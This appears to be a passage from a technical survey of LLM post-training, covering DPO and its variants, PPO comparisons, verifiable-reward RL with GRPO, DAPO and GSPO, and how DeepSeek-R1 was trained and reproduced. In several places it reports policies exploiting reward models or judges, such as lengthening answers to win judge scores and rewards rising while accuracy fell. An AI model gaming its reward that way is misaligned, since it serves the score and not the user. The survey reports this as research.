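DPO made the 70B model's answers 40% longer, and the judge probably scored them higher partly because of their length. The 7B model's gain is the most suspect, because its AlpacaEval win rate rose by 11 points while its MT-Bench score did not rise. Zephyr's answers were even longer, averaging 2,721 on the same measure, two and a half times as long as GPT-4's. Tunstall and colleagues themselves warned that GPT-4, as a judge, gives higher scores to wordy answers even when they may be wrong.

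Preference training can lengthen answers in two ways. First, labelers tend to prefer longer answers, so the chosen answers in the data are longer on average, and DPO can exaggerate even a small difference, as it did with bold headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. Second, DPO's loss sums the log-ratios of each answer's tokens, so the same small change per token produces a larger margin when the chosen answer is long. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, an answer of 300 tokens gains 3 and one of 100 tokens gains only 1.

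If the judge has the same preferences as the labeler, the benchmark score rises whether or not the answers are more useful. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues, some of whom had built AlpacaFarm, released a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which models wrote the answers, how much the answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate. The result estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's.

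Before the regression corrected for length, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be brief and 64.3% when it was asked to be wordy. After the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The regression removes only the effect of length, so a model can still gain from lists, headings or a confident tone.

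Length bias also affected later work. Geng and Lambert recall that during the development of Olmo 3, some models did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use. They name length bias as a cause.

### What IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO change

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. It is the same when these are +0.5 and −0.5 as when they are −1 and −2, although in the second case the chosen answer has become less probable. DPO can therefore lower the probability of the chosen answer, as long as it lowers that of the rejected answer by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to other answers, which labelers have not compared with either of these two.

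*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) gives an extreme example in which the reference model assigns two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of zero. The preference data contain one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. If the trained policy gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$. A policy that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. PPO could not produce this policy, because its KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives. In a small simulation with eight possible answers, DPO moved probability to answers absent from the preference data, in one case raising it from 0.11 to 0.23.

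**IPO** (identity preference optimization) addresses a related fault. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that RLHF replaces comparisons with numerical scores. Most pairs have only one label, so the data imply that the chosen answer always wins, and the Bradley–Terry formula can express certainty only through an infinite gap in reward. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large $\beta$ is. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains the objection, a separately learned reward function had been an important restraint, and without it a policy may end up always giving the same answer. IPO sets a fixed target for the margin instead:

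$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(h_w-h_l-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5. Once the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, any further gain increases the loss. But a fixed target can be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) derives from the formula. If the reference model makes the rejected answer 400 times as probable as the chosen one, a policy that meets this target exactly will still give the rejected answer a higher probability.

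**KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) does away with pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, argued that comparisons are scarce and expensive, whereas a simple judgment that an answer is good or bad is much easier to collect. They took their loss from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Here the reference point $z_0$ is the current KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. For an answer with log-ratio $h$, the loss is

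$$\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(h-z_0))\big)\ \text{ if it is good},\qquad \lambda_U\big(1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-h))\big)\ \text{ if it is bad}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can compensate for an imbalance between good and bad labels. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when the team split DPO's pairs into separate good and bad answers. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. With a strong enough base model, KTO worked without prior SFT, which Zephyr's developers had found indispensable for DPO.

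Ethayarajh and colleagues did not present KTO as the best loss for every purpose. In an earlier comparison of other methods, they trained models on fixed answers using a simplified PPO with rewards of only +1 and −1. The simplified PPO did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, Llama 30B. For models of up to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods compared gained much over SFT alone. KTO is still used for special purposes. *MR-Align* (2025), for instance, builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

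**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimization) merges SFT and preference training into one stage and drops the reference model. Its loss is the usual SFT loss on the chosen answer plus a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}\Big)$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the two answers. Plain SFT on good answers also makes bad answers in a similar style more probable, and the penalty counteracts this. The SFT term directly counters any fall in the chosen answer's probability. According to *ORPO* (2024), the better of two models trained this way from Mistral 7B scored 7.32 on MT-Bench, almost the same as Zephyr, which was trained in two stages.

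**SimPO** (simple preference optimization), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, also drops the reference model. It addresses both DPO's bias toward length and a mismatch between training and use: DPO trains a ratio between two models, but only one of them writes the answers. SimPO's reward is the policy's own average log-probability per token, and the chosen answer has to win by at least a set margin $\gamma$:

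$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{n_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{n_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

where $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the answers. Without a reference model, only a low learning rate and varied data keep the policy close to its starting point.

Comparisons among these losses are fragile because each loss's results depend on its settings. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses 0.01 for $\beta$, which the SimPO team had found best for DPO. When the developers of the Dutch chat model described in *GEITje 7B Ultra* (2024) tried 0.01, the model repeated itself and made things up, so they had to return to 0.1. The source of the answers also varies. Zephyr's developers used the answers already in the UltraFeedback dataset, while the SimPO team had the model write new answers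 to UltraFeedback's prompts and labeled them with PairRM, a small ranking model, so a result from one setup may not hold in the other.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, January 2026) found that practitioners still had no clear guidance on which method to choose. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute borrowed one idea from these methods, dividing each log-ratio in DPO by the answer's length, but kept the reference model. *Tulu 3* (2024) also reports a search over learning rates for the 70B model, which ended at $2 \times 10^{-7}$, less than half the rate for Tülu 2.

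### DPO against PPO

By early 2024, DPO models led the academic benchmarks, while the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude used reinforcement learning with a reward model. Xu and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, suspected that academic groups had been running PPO badly. They compared PPO with DPO on dialogue, safety and competitive programming. They also tested an iterative form of DPO, in which the current model writes new answers, a reward model or program tests label them, and DPO trains the model again on the labeled answers.

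| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness score on the same prompts | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition problems from the same set | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

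Starting from a model fine-tuned only on Alpaca data, DPO reached a safety rate of 55.4%, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Fine-tuning first on safe answers from the preference dataset raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe, and then those in which both were safe, raised it to 95.8%, but removing the safe pairs made the model much less helpful. Xu and colleagues concluded that DPO performs worse when the answers in the preference pairs differ from what the model itself would write.

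PPO also needed careful tuning. With a batch size of 64, it cut the success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, and a group that stopped there would have drawn the opposite conclusion about PPO and DPO. Normalizing the advantages brought the rate back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised it to 44.4%.

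The gap between PPO and DPO on programming tasks is weaker evidence about learning from preferences than its size suggests. PPO received a reward of 10 whenever a program passed all its tests, a method now known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On CodeContests, DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset and ended up writing meaningless snippets, a sign that the run collapsed. The gap was smaller on ordinary dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% to 28%.

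Later in 2024, Ivison and others from the Tülu team published *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which varied one component of preference training at a time, starting from Tülu 2 13B. The largest gains came from better preference data:

| Component changed | Largest improvement |
|---|---|
| Better preference data | 8% in instruction-following and truthfulness |
| PPO instead of DPO | 2.5% in math, 1.2% in general domains |
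| A larger reward model for PPO | 5% in math, little elsewhere |

These are the best cases for each component, so they can't be added together. The fourth component, additional prompts for PPO, mattered least. Like Xu and colleagues, the study found that PPO is better than DPO when both are run well, but by a much smaller margin. A group with a limited budget would gain more from replacing a poor dataset than from replacing DPO.

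The gains from DPO also depend on the dataset in newer models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied DPO to the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of five public datasets. The model's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, rose by between 2 and 10 points. Its grade-school math score rose by between 0.6 and 6 points, while its MMLU score changed by less than one point in every case.

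Lambert estimated in March 2026 that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance, at far lower cost and with much simpler code. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, though he has used DPO in Zephyr, Tülu 2 and 3, and Olmo 2 and 3.

### DPO in current recipes

The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, from late 2025, keeps a DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. Geng and Lambert note that Hugging Face arrived at a similar way of building preference pairs for SmolLM3, a small open model. They also found that the best SFT model is not always the best starting point for DPO. In one case, the weaker of two SFT models became much stronger than the other after DPO, so developers who choose a model before preference training may discard the better one.

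Amazon's Rufus-Air instead uses on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own answers as scored by a reward model. This avoids the mismatch between old pairs and new answers that Xu and colleagues identified, but it again requires compute to generate answers during training and risks over-optimizing the reward model. Chang and colleagues report that the finished model beat GLM-4.5-Air, which the Chinese company Z.ai post-trained from the same base model, on every benchmark they reported except the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, where a language model judges open-ended answers.

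## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reward models make mistakes, and a policy that trains against one for long enough exploits them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program, called a verifier, that tests whether the answer is right. The method suits mathematics, code and instructions with exact rules, but not requests such as writing a good poem.

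### Programs in place of a reward model

For a math problem, the verifier extracts the final answer from the model's text and compares it with the known solution. For a programming task, it runs the model's code on unit tests, each with an input and an expected output. For an instruction with a format rule, it checks the rule, for example by counting words when there is a minimum length. The reward is usually binary, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026, *DÉJÀQ*). *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) also includes graded scores such as F1, which gives partial credit.

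Models often ignored the requested answer format on the MATH benchmark, so the Tülu 3 team searched their output for the final answer in three ways. Using only one of these could lower a model's score by up to 10 points. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite its math problems so that every answer was a whole number. One problem originally had the answer $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. The new version states that the answer has the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k + m + n$, so the verifier only has to recognize 19.

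### The RLVR stage of Tülu 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024) introduced the name RLVR, though other groups had already rewarded models for correct math answers or for code that ran properly. Tülu 3 made RLVR the last stage in training a general chat model, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

The team used 29,946 prompts: 7,473 from the GSM8K training set, 7,500 from the MATH training set, and 14,973 instructions with added rules like those in IFEval. They trained the model with PPO. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer 0, minus the usual KL penalty. Adding a reward model's score to the verifier's reward gave worse results than using the verifier's reward alone. The table shows scores before and after this stage.

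| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Average of all tests | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

Most of the gains were small, even though the training prompts closely resembled the tests. The largest gain, on MATH at 405B, was partly a recovery from the previous stage, in which DPO had lowered the score from 63.4 to 59.9. At 8B, the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

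A policy can still over-optimize when a verifier supplies the reward. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all tests usually fell. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but did worse on other tests. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### GRPO

Most later work on RLVR uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. DeepSeek introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it for its reasoning model R1. GRPO removes PPO's value model, which is about as large as the policy and hard to train when only the last token receives a score. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Answer $y_i$ with reward $R_i$ has the advantage

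$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

Every token in the answer shares this advantage. The objective is PPO's clipped one, averaged first over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers, with the KL penalty as a separate term:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\ell_{i,1}+\ell_{i,2}+\cdots+\ell_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),\qquad \ell_{i,t}=\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

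Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the same probability ratio as in PPO.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433$, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Rewards of 10 and 0 would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation would also be ten times larger. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

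In DeepSeek's first experiments, the rewards still came from a learned reward model. Trained with 64 sampled answers per question, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH, ahead of every open model of up to 70 billion parameters in the comparison.

### DAPO

Yu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, ran plain GRPO on the base model Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30% on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems. DeepSeek had reported 47% for reinforcement learning on the same base model. The team concluded that DeepSeek's report had probably left out important details. Their modified version of GRPO, called DAPO, reached 50%, and they released its code and data.

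One fault was that the policy's answers to a prompt soon became nearly identical, so it stopped trying new approaches. The team traced this to the upper clipping limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 in a single batch, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28, so a token that reaches the limit in every batch needs 10 batches instead of 13 to rise from 0.01 to 0.1. The lower limit stays at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

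Another fault is that a prompt has no effect on the update when all its answers receive the same reward. Such prompts become more common as the model improves, so fewer prompts in each batch contribute. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards them and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Röpke and colleagues have the model rewrite problems during training and favor those with a high value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of success. This value is highest for problems the model solves half the time.

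GRPO also gives every answer equal weight, whatever its length, so each token in a long answer counts for less. As a result, the model learns too little from each token of good long reasoning, and the loss penalizes long stretches of gibberish too lightly. DAPO's token-level loss instead averages over all tokens in the group.

Some answers reach the length limit before they finish, and treating them as wrong can punish sound reasoning. The team first excluded these answers from the loss, then added a penalty that grows gradually from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480. They also dropped the KL penalty, because a model that learns to reason at length has to diverge far from the initial model.

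The team added the repairs one after another:

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + exclude unfinished answers | 36 |
| + higher upper clip | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

Each gain depends on the fixes already in place, so dynamic sampling may not add 8 points in another recipe. The token-level loss added only one point, but the team kept it because it made training more stable. DAPO overtook DeepSeek's result with half as many training steps, although dynamic sampling generates more answers per step. Yu and colleagues report that the extra answers did not noticeably lengthen training, because most of the generation time is spent waiting for the longest answers.

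Verma, who trained models on one or a few GPUs, found that a higher clip limit alone was not enough to stabilize a search agent.

### Dr. GRPO

Answers often grow longer during RLVR. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that part of this growth could come from GRPO's formula, although many researchers took the growth as a sign that models were learning to reason.

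Dividing by answer length causes this bias. Take two wrong answers with an advantage of −0.58, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000. The penalty per token is 0.0058 for the first and 0.00058 for the second, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it favors short ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same bias. In its experiments, a simpler training method produced longer answers when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones, which suggests that the wrong answers cause the added length.

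Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. It doubles the advantages when 4 of 8 answers are correct but triples them when 1 or 7 are.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the resulting method Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It is almost the same as RLOO. With eight answers per prompt, each advantage is exactly seven eighths of RLOO's. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Dr. GRPO matched GRPO's accuracy and made wrong answers much shorter.

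The same team found the length bias in public PPO code, although PPO's published formula does not contain it. TRL, OpenRLHF and verl all divided the loss by the length of the answer. The team suspects that programmers carried this habit over from pretraining, where every text fills a window of fixed length and the division introduces no such bias.

### Mismatch between sampling and training software

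To save time, most systems generate answers with one program, such as vLLM, and compute the updates with another, such as FSDP. Both load the same weights but add numbers in different orders and sometimes at different precisions. Computer arithmetic rounds at every step, so the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

The difference is usually small but can be extreme. Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small average difference in each batch but differences of up to 1.0 on single tokens. As a result, training that looks on-policy uses answers from a slightly different policy.

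*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this error from the ordinary change in the policy between updates. The mismatch ratio is $p/q$, where $p$ is the token's probability in the training program and $q$ is its probability in the sampling program, both computed with the same weights. A common correction, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's part of the update by this ratio, up to a cap. If $q$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.25, the token counts half as much. If $q$ is 0.1 and $p$ is 0.9, the ratio is 9, and a cap of 2, for example, stops the token from dominating the update. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that the correction stabilized training even when the sampling program used much lower precision.

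The correction is incomplete because it adjusts the probability of the next token but not the probability of the text before it. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all tokens in the answer. If each ratio were 1.01, the product over 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000, which is too large to use. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that truncated corrections sometimes only postponed a collapse, and proposed changing the learning-rate schedule instead. The open library verl now includes several corrections, and its documentation, *Rollout Correction*, lists different number formats and different software among the causes of the mismatch.

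### GSPO and mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. This causes another problem for GRPO, because an update can change which experts are active. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that about 10% of the experts active for the same answer changed after each update to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These changes make the token ratios $\rho_{i,t}$ fluctuate, even if the answer as a whole is about as probable as before.

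The Qwen team at Alibaba had been handling this with Routing Replay, which records the experts active for the old policy and makes the new policy use the same ones when computing the ratios. Plain GRPO did not train the model properly without it, but it takes extra memory and communication. Their new method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

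This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token becomes twice as probable and another half as probable, the two changes cancel. Averaging also keeps $s_i$ very close to 1, so the clip range runs only from 0.0003 below 1 to 0.0004 above it. If $s_i$ falls outside this range in the direction that the update favors, GSPO leaves the whole answer out of the update.

GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay and scored higher than GRPO with Routing Replay for the same compute, even though GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Zheng and colleagues took this as evidence that GRPO's token-level updates are mostly noise. They argue that an importance ratio can correct for a change of policy only when averaged over many samples, and GRPO has just one sample per token position. They also expect GSPO to tolerate the mismatch between sampling and training software, but did not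 test this.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) argues instead that the clip contributes far more than the ratio to GRPO's success. GSPO changes both the ratio and the clip, so its success does not show which of them matters.

### How results grow with compute

Most of these repairs come from a single group's experiments at one scale. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared many of them in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. The researchers, most of whom did the work at Meta, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 held-out problems from the same dataset. They described its success rate $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

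$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting rate, and $A$ is the ceiling the rate approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, a run has made 80% of its total gain at twice $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$.

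The team combined the best existing methods in a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the curve's estimated ceiling.

| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher | Passed the 8B model with a sixth of its compute |
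| Limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| GSPO or CISPO loss instead of DAPO's | Much higher in the first tests | Faster with CISPO |
| 32-bit precision in the final layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 in the first tests | No clear gain |
| Updating the sampler's weights while it generates | About the same | Much faster |
| How to scale the advantages | About the same | About the same |
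| 8 to 32 answers per prompt, same total | About the same | About the same |

The 32-bit precision reduces the mismatch between the sampling and training programs. CISPO, a loss from the Chinese company MiniMax, keeps a ratio for each token but caps it, so that no token drops out of the update. It did slightly better than GSPO late in training. ScaleRL used it without instability on a mixture-of-experts model, so token-level ratios can work for such models too. The result for scaling advantages suggests that the difficulty bias in GRPO matters little, at least on this dataset.

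The division between ceiling and speed is less firm than the table implies. Khatri and colleagues later reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most versions had nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Going back to DAPO's loss lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed the ceiling, and 32-bit precision made little difference on the 8B model, though it helped the mixture-of-experts model. Several of these choices probably fix overlapping problems, so each looks more important when the others are missing. The ceilings also apply only to problems like those in training. With small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while the success rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

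Methods that lead at a small compute budget can fall behind at a larger one, so a single score, as in DAPO's ablation, cannot show whether a fix raised the highest score training can reach or only sped up training. Fitting a curve can show this, but the fits in this study began only after about 1,500 GPU-hours, nearly three times as many as the whole RLVR run for Tülu 3 8B.

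## Reproducing DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, and *Open-R1*, Hugging Face's announcement of a reproduction project, calls the recipe "a well kept secret". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well, with a report on its training. Open groups had a company's description to work from, as they had with InstructGPT, but this time they could also download the model and train their own models on its answers.

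### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, of an earlier experiment called R1-Zero, and of six smaller models trained on R1's answers. It did not release the training code, the problems used for reinforcement learning, or the roughly 800,000 examples used for SFT. R1 is therefore open-weight but not fully open.

The main account of the training is Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1*. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in Nature in September 2025 and added many settings missing from the January report. These include the clipping limit $\epsilon$ in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek set to 10. At this setting, training on a single batch can reward making a token up to 11 times as probable, compared with 1.2 times at the usual setting and 1.28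 times in DAPO. Guo and colleagues write that a low limit cuts off learning from many tokens and that a very high one can make training unstable.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to test whether reinforcement learning alone could teach a base model to reason. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek skipped SFT and used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

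Each GRPO training step sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for using the tags. To avoid over-optimization, DeepSeek used no learned reward model here. The KL penalty was very small (0.001), and every 400 steps the team replaced the reference model with the current policy, so the model could move far from its starting point.

Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem several times and its most common answer was used. The answers also grew much longer. Both accuracy and length jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000.

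R1-Zero's post-training included no worked examples, but its base model's pretraining data probably did. Guo and colleagues found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages used for pretraining. As a check, they ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1 existed. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, so the method does not depend on text copied from earlier reasoning models.

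R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, was hard to read and did badly on ordinary requests.

### The four stages of R1

To fix these faults, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. **First SFT.** The team sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The base model then trained on a few thousand of these examples.
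2. **First reinforcement learning.** The model trained on problems with checkable answers, as R1-Zero had, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered performance in a smaller test, but it made the reasoning easier to read.
3. **Second SFT.** The team sampled many solutions from the stage 2 model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
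4. **Second reinforcement learning.** This stage combined checkable problems with general requests scored by reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the policy to exploit them.

The table shows scores after each stage. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

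| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 79.2 | 75.7 | 63.4 | – | – |

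R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on competition math, and it scored lower on science. The four stages mainly improved coding, instruction-following and the quality of open-ended answers.

The computing cost was low. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same machines. At $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek put the total cost at $294,000: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the SFT data and $82,000 for R1. The base model had already cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Raschka (2025) cautions in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that the base-model estimate covers only the final training run, not salaries or earlier experiments.

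DeepSeek also compared two ways to make a smaller reasoning model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning, led to a score of 72.6 on AIME 2024. Training the same base model with R1-Zero's reinforcement learning method for more than 10,000 steps led to a score of 47.0. Outside groups tried both approaches.

### Distillation with a thousand examples

Sky-T1, the first project to attract attention, came out shortly before R1 and did not use it. NovaSky, a Berkeley group, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. Training cost less than $450, and the model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024.

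Two teams then fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on far fewer examples. The s1 team chose 1,000 difficult and varied questions and took the solutions from a Google Gemini model. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The team also used budget forcing, which added the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning so that it continued. With this, s1 reached about 57% on AIME 2024. LIMO, named after the LIMA study, reached about the same score with 817 selected examples.

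These results were about 15 points below those of DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The student model was also already strong in mathematics, so the results do not show that a thousand examples are enough for a weaker model.

### What OpenThoughts found

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices matter in reasoning data. They changed one step of the process at a time, generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight math, code and science benchmarks. Several findings went against common practice:

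- **Question sources.** The team tested 27 sources of code questions, 21 of math and 14 of science. Questions written by a language model gave the best math average, 58.8, and human-written ones from the NuminaMath collection gave 58.5. Another math source gave only 38.6. Using the best one or two sources worked better than mixing 8 or 16 for the sake of variety.
- **Teachers.** QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although it scored lower on the benchmarks and has about a twentieth as many parameters.
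- **Answer filters.** The team tried many ways of removing wrong or poor answers, and none improved the student significantly.
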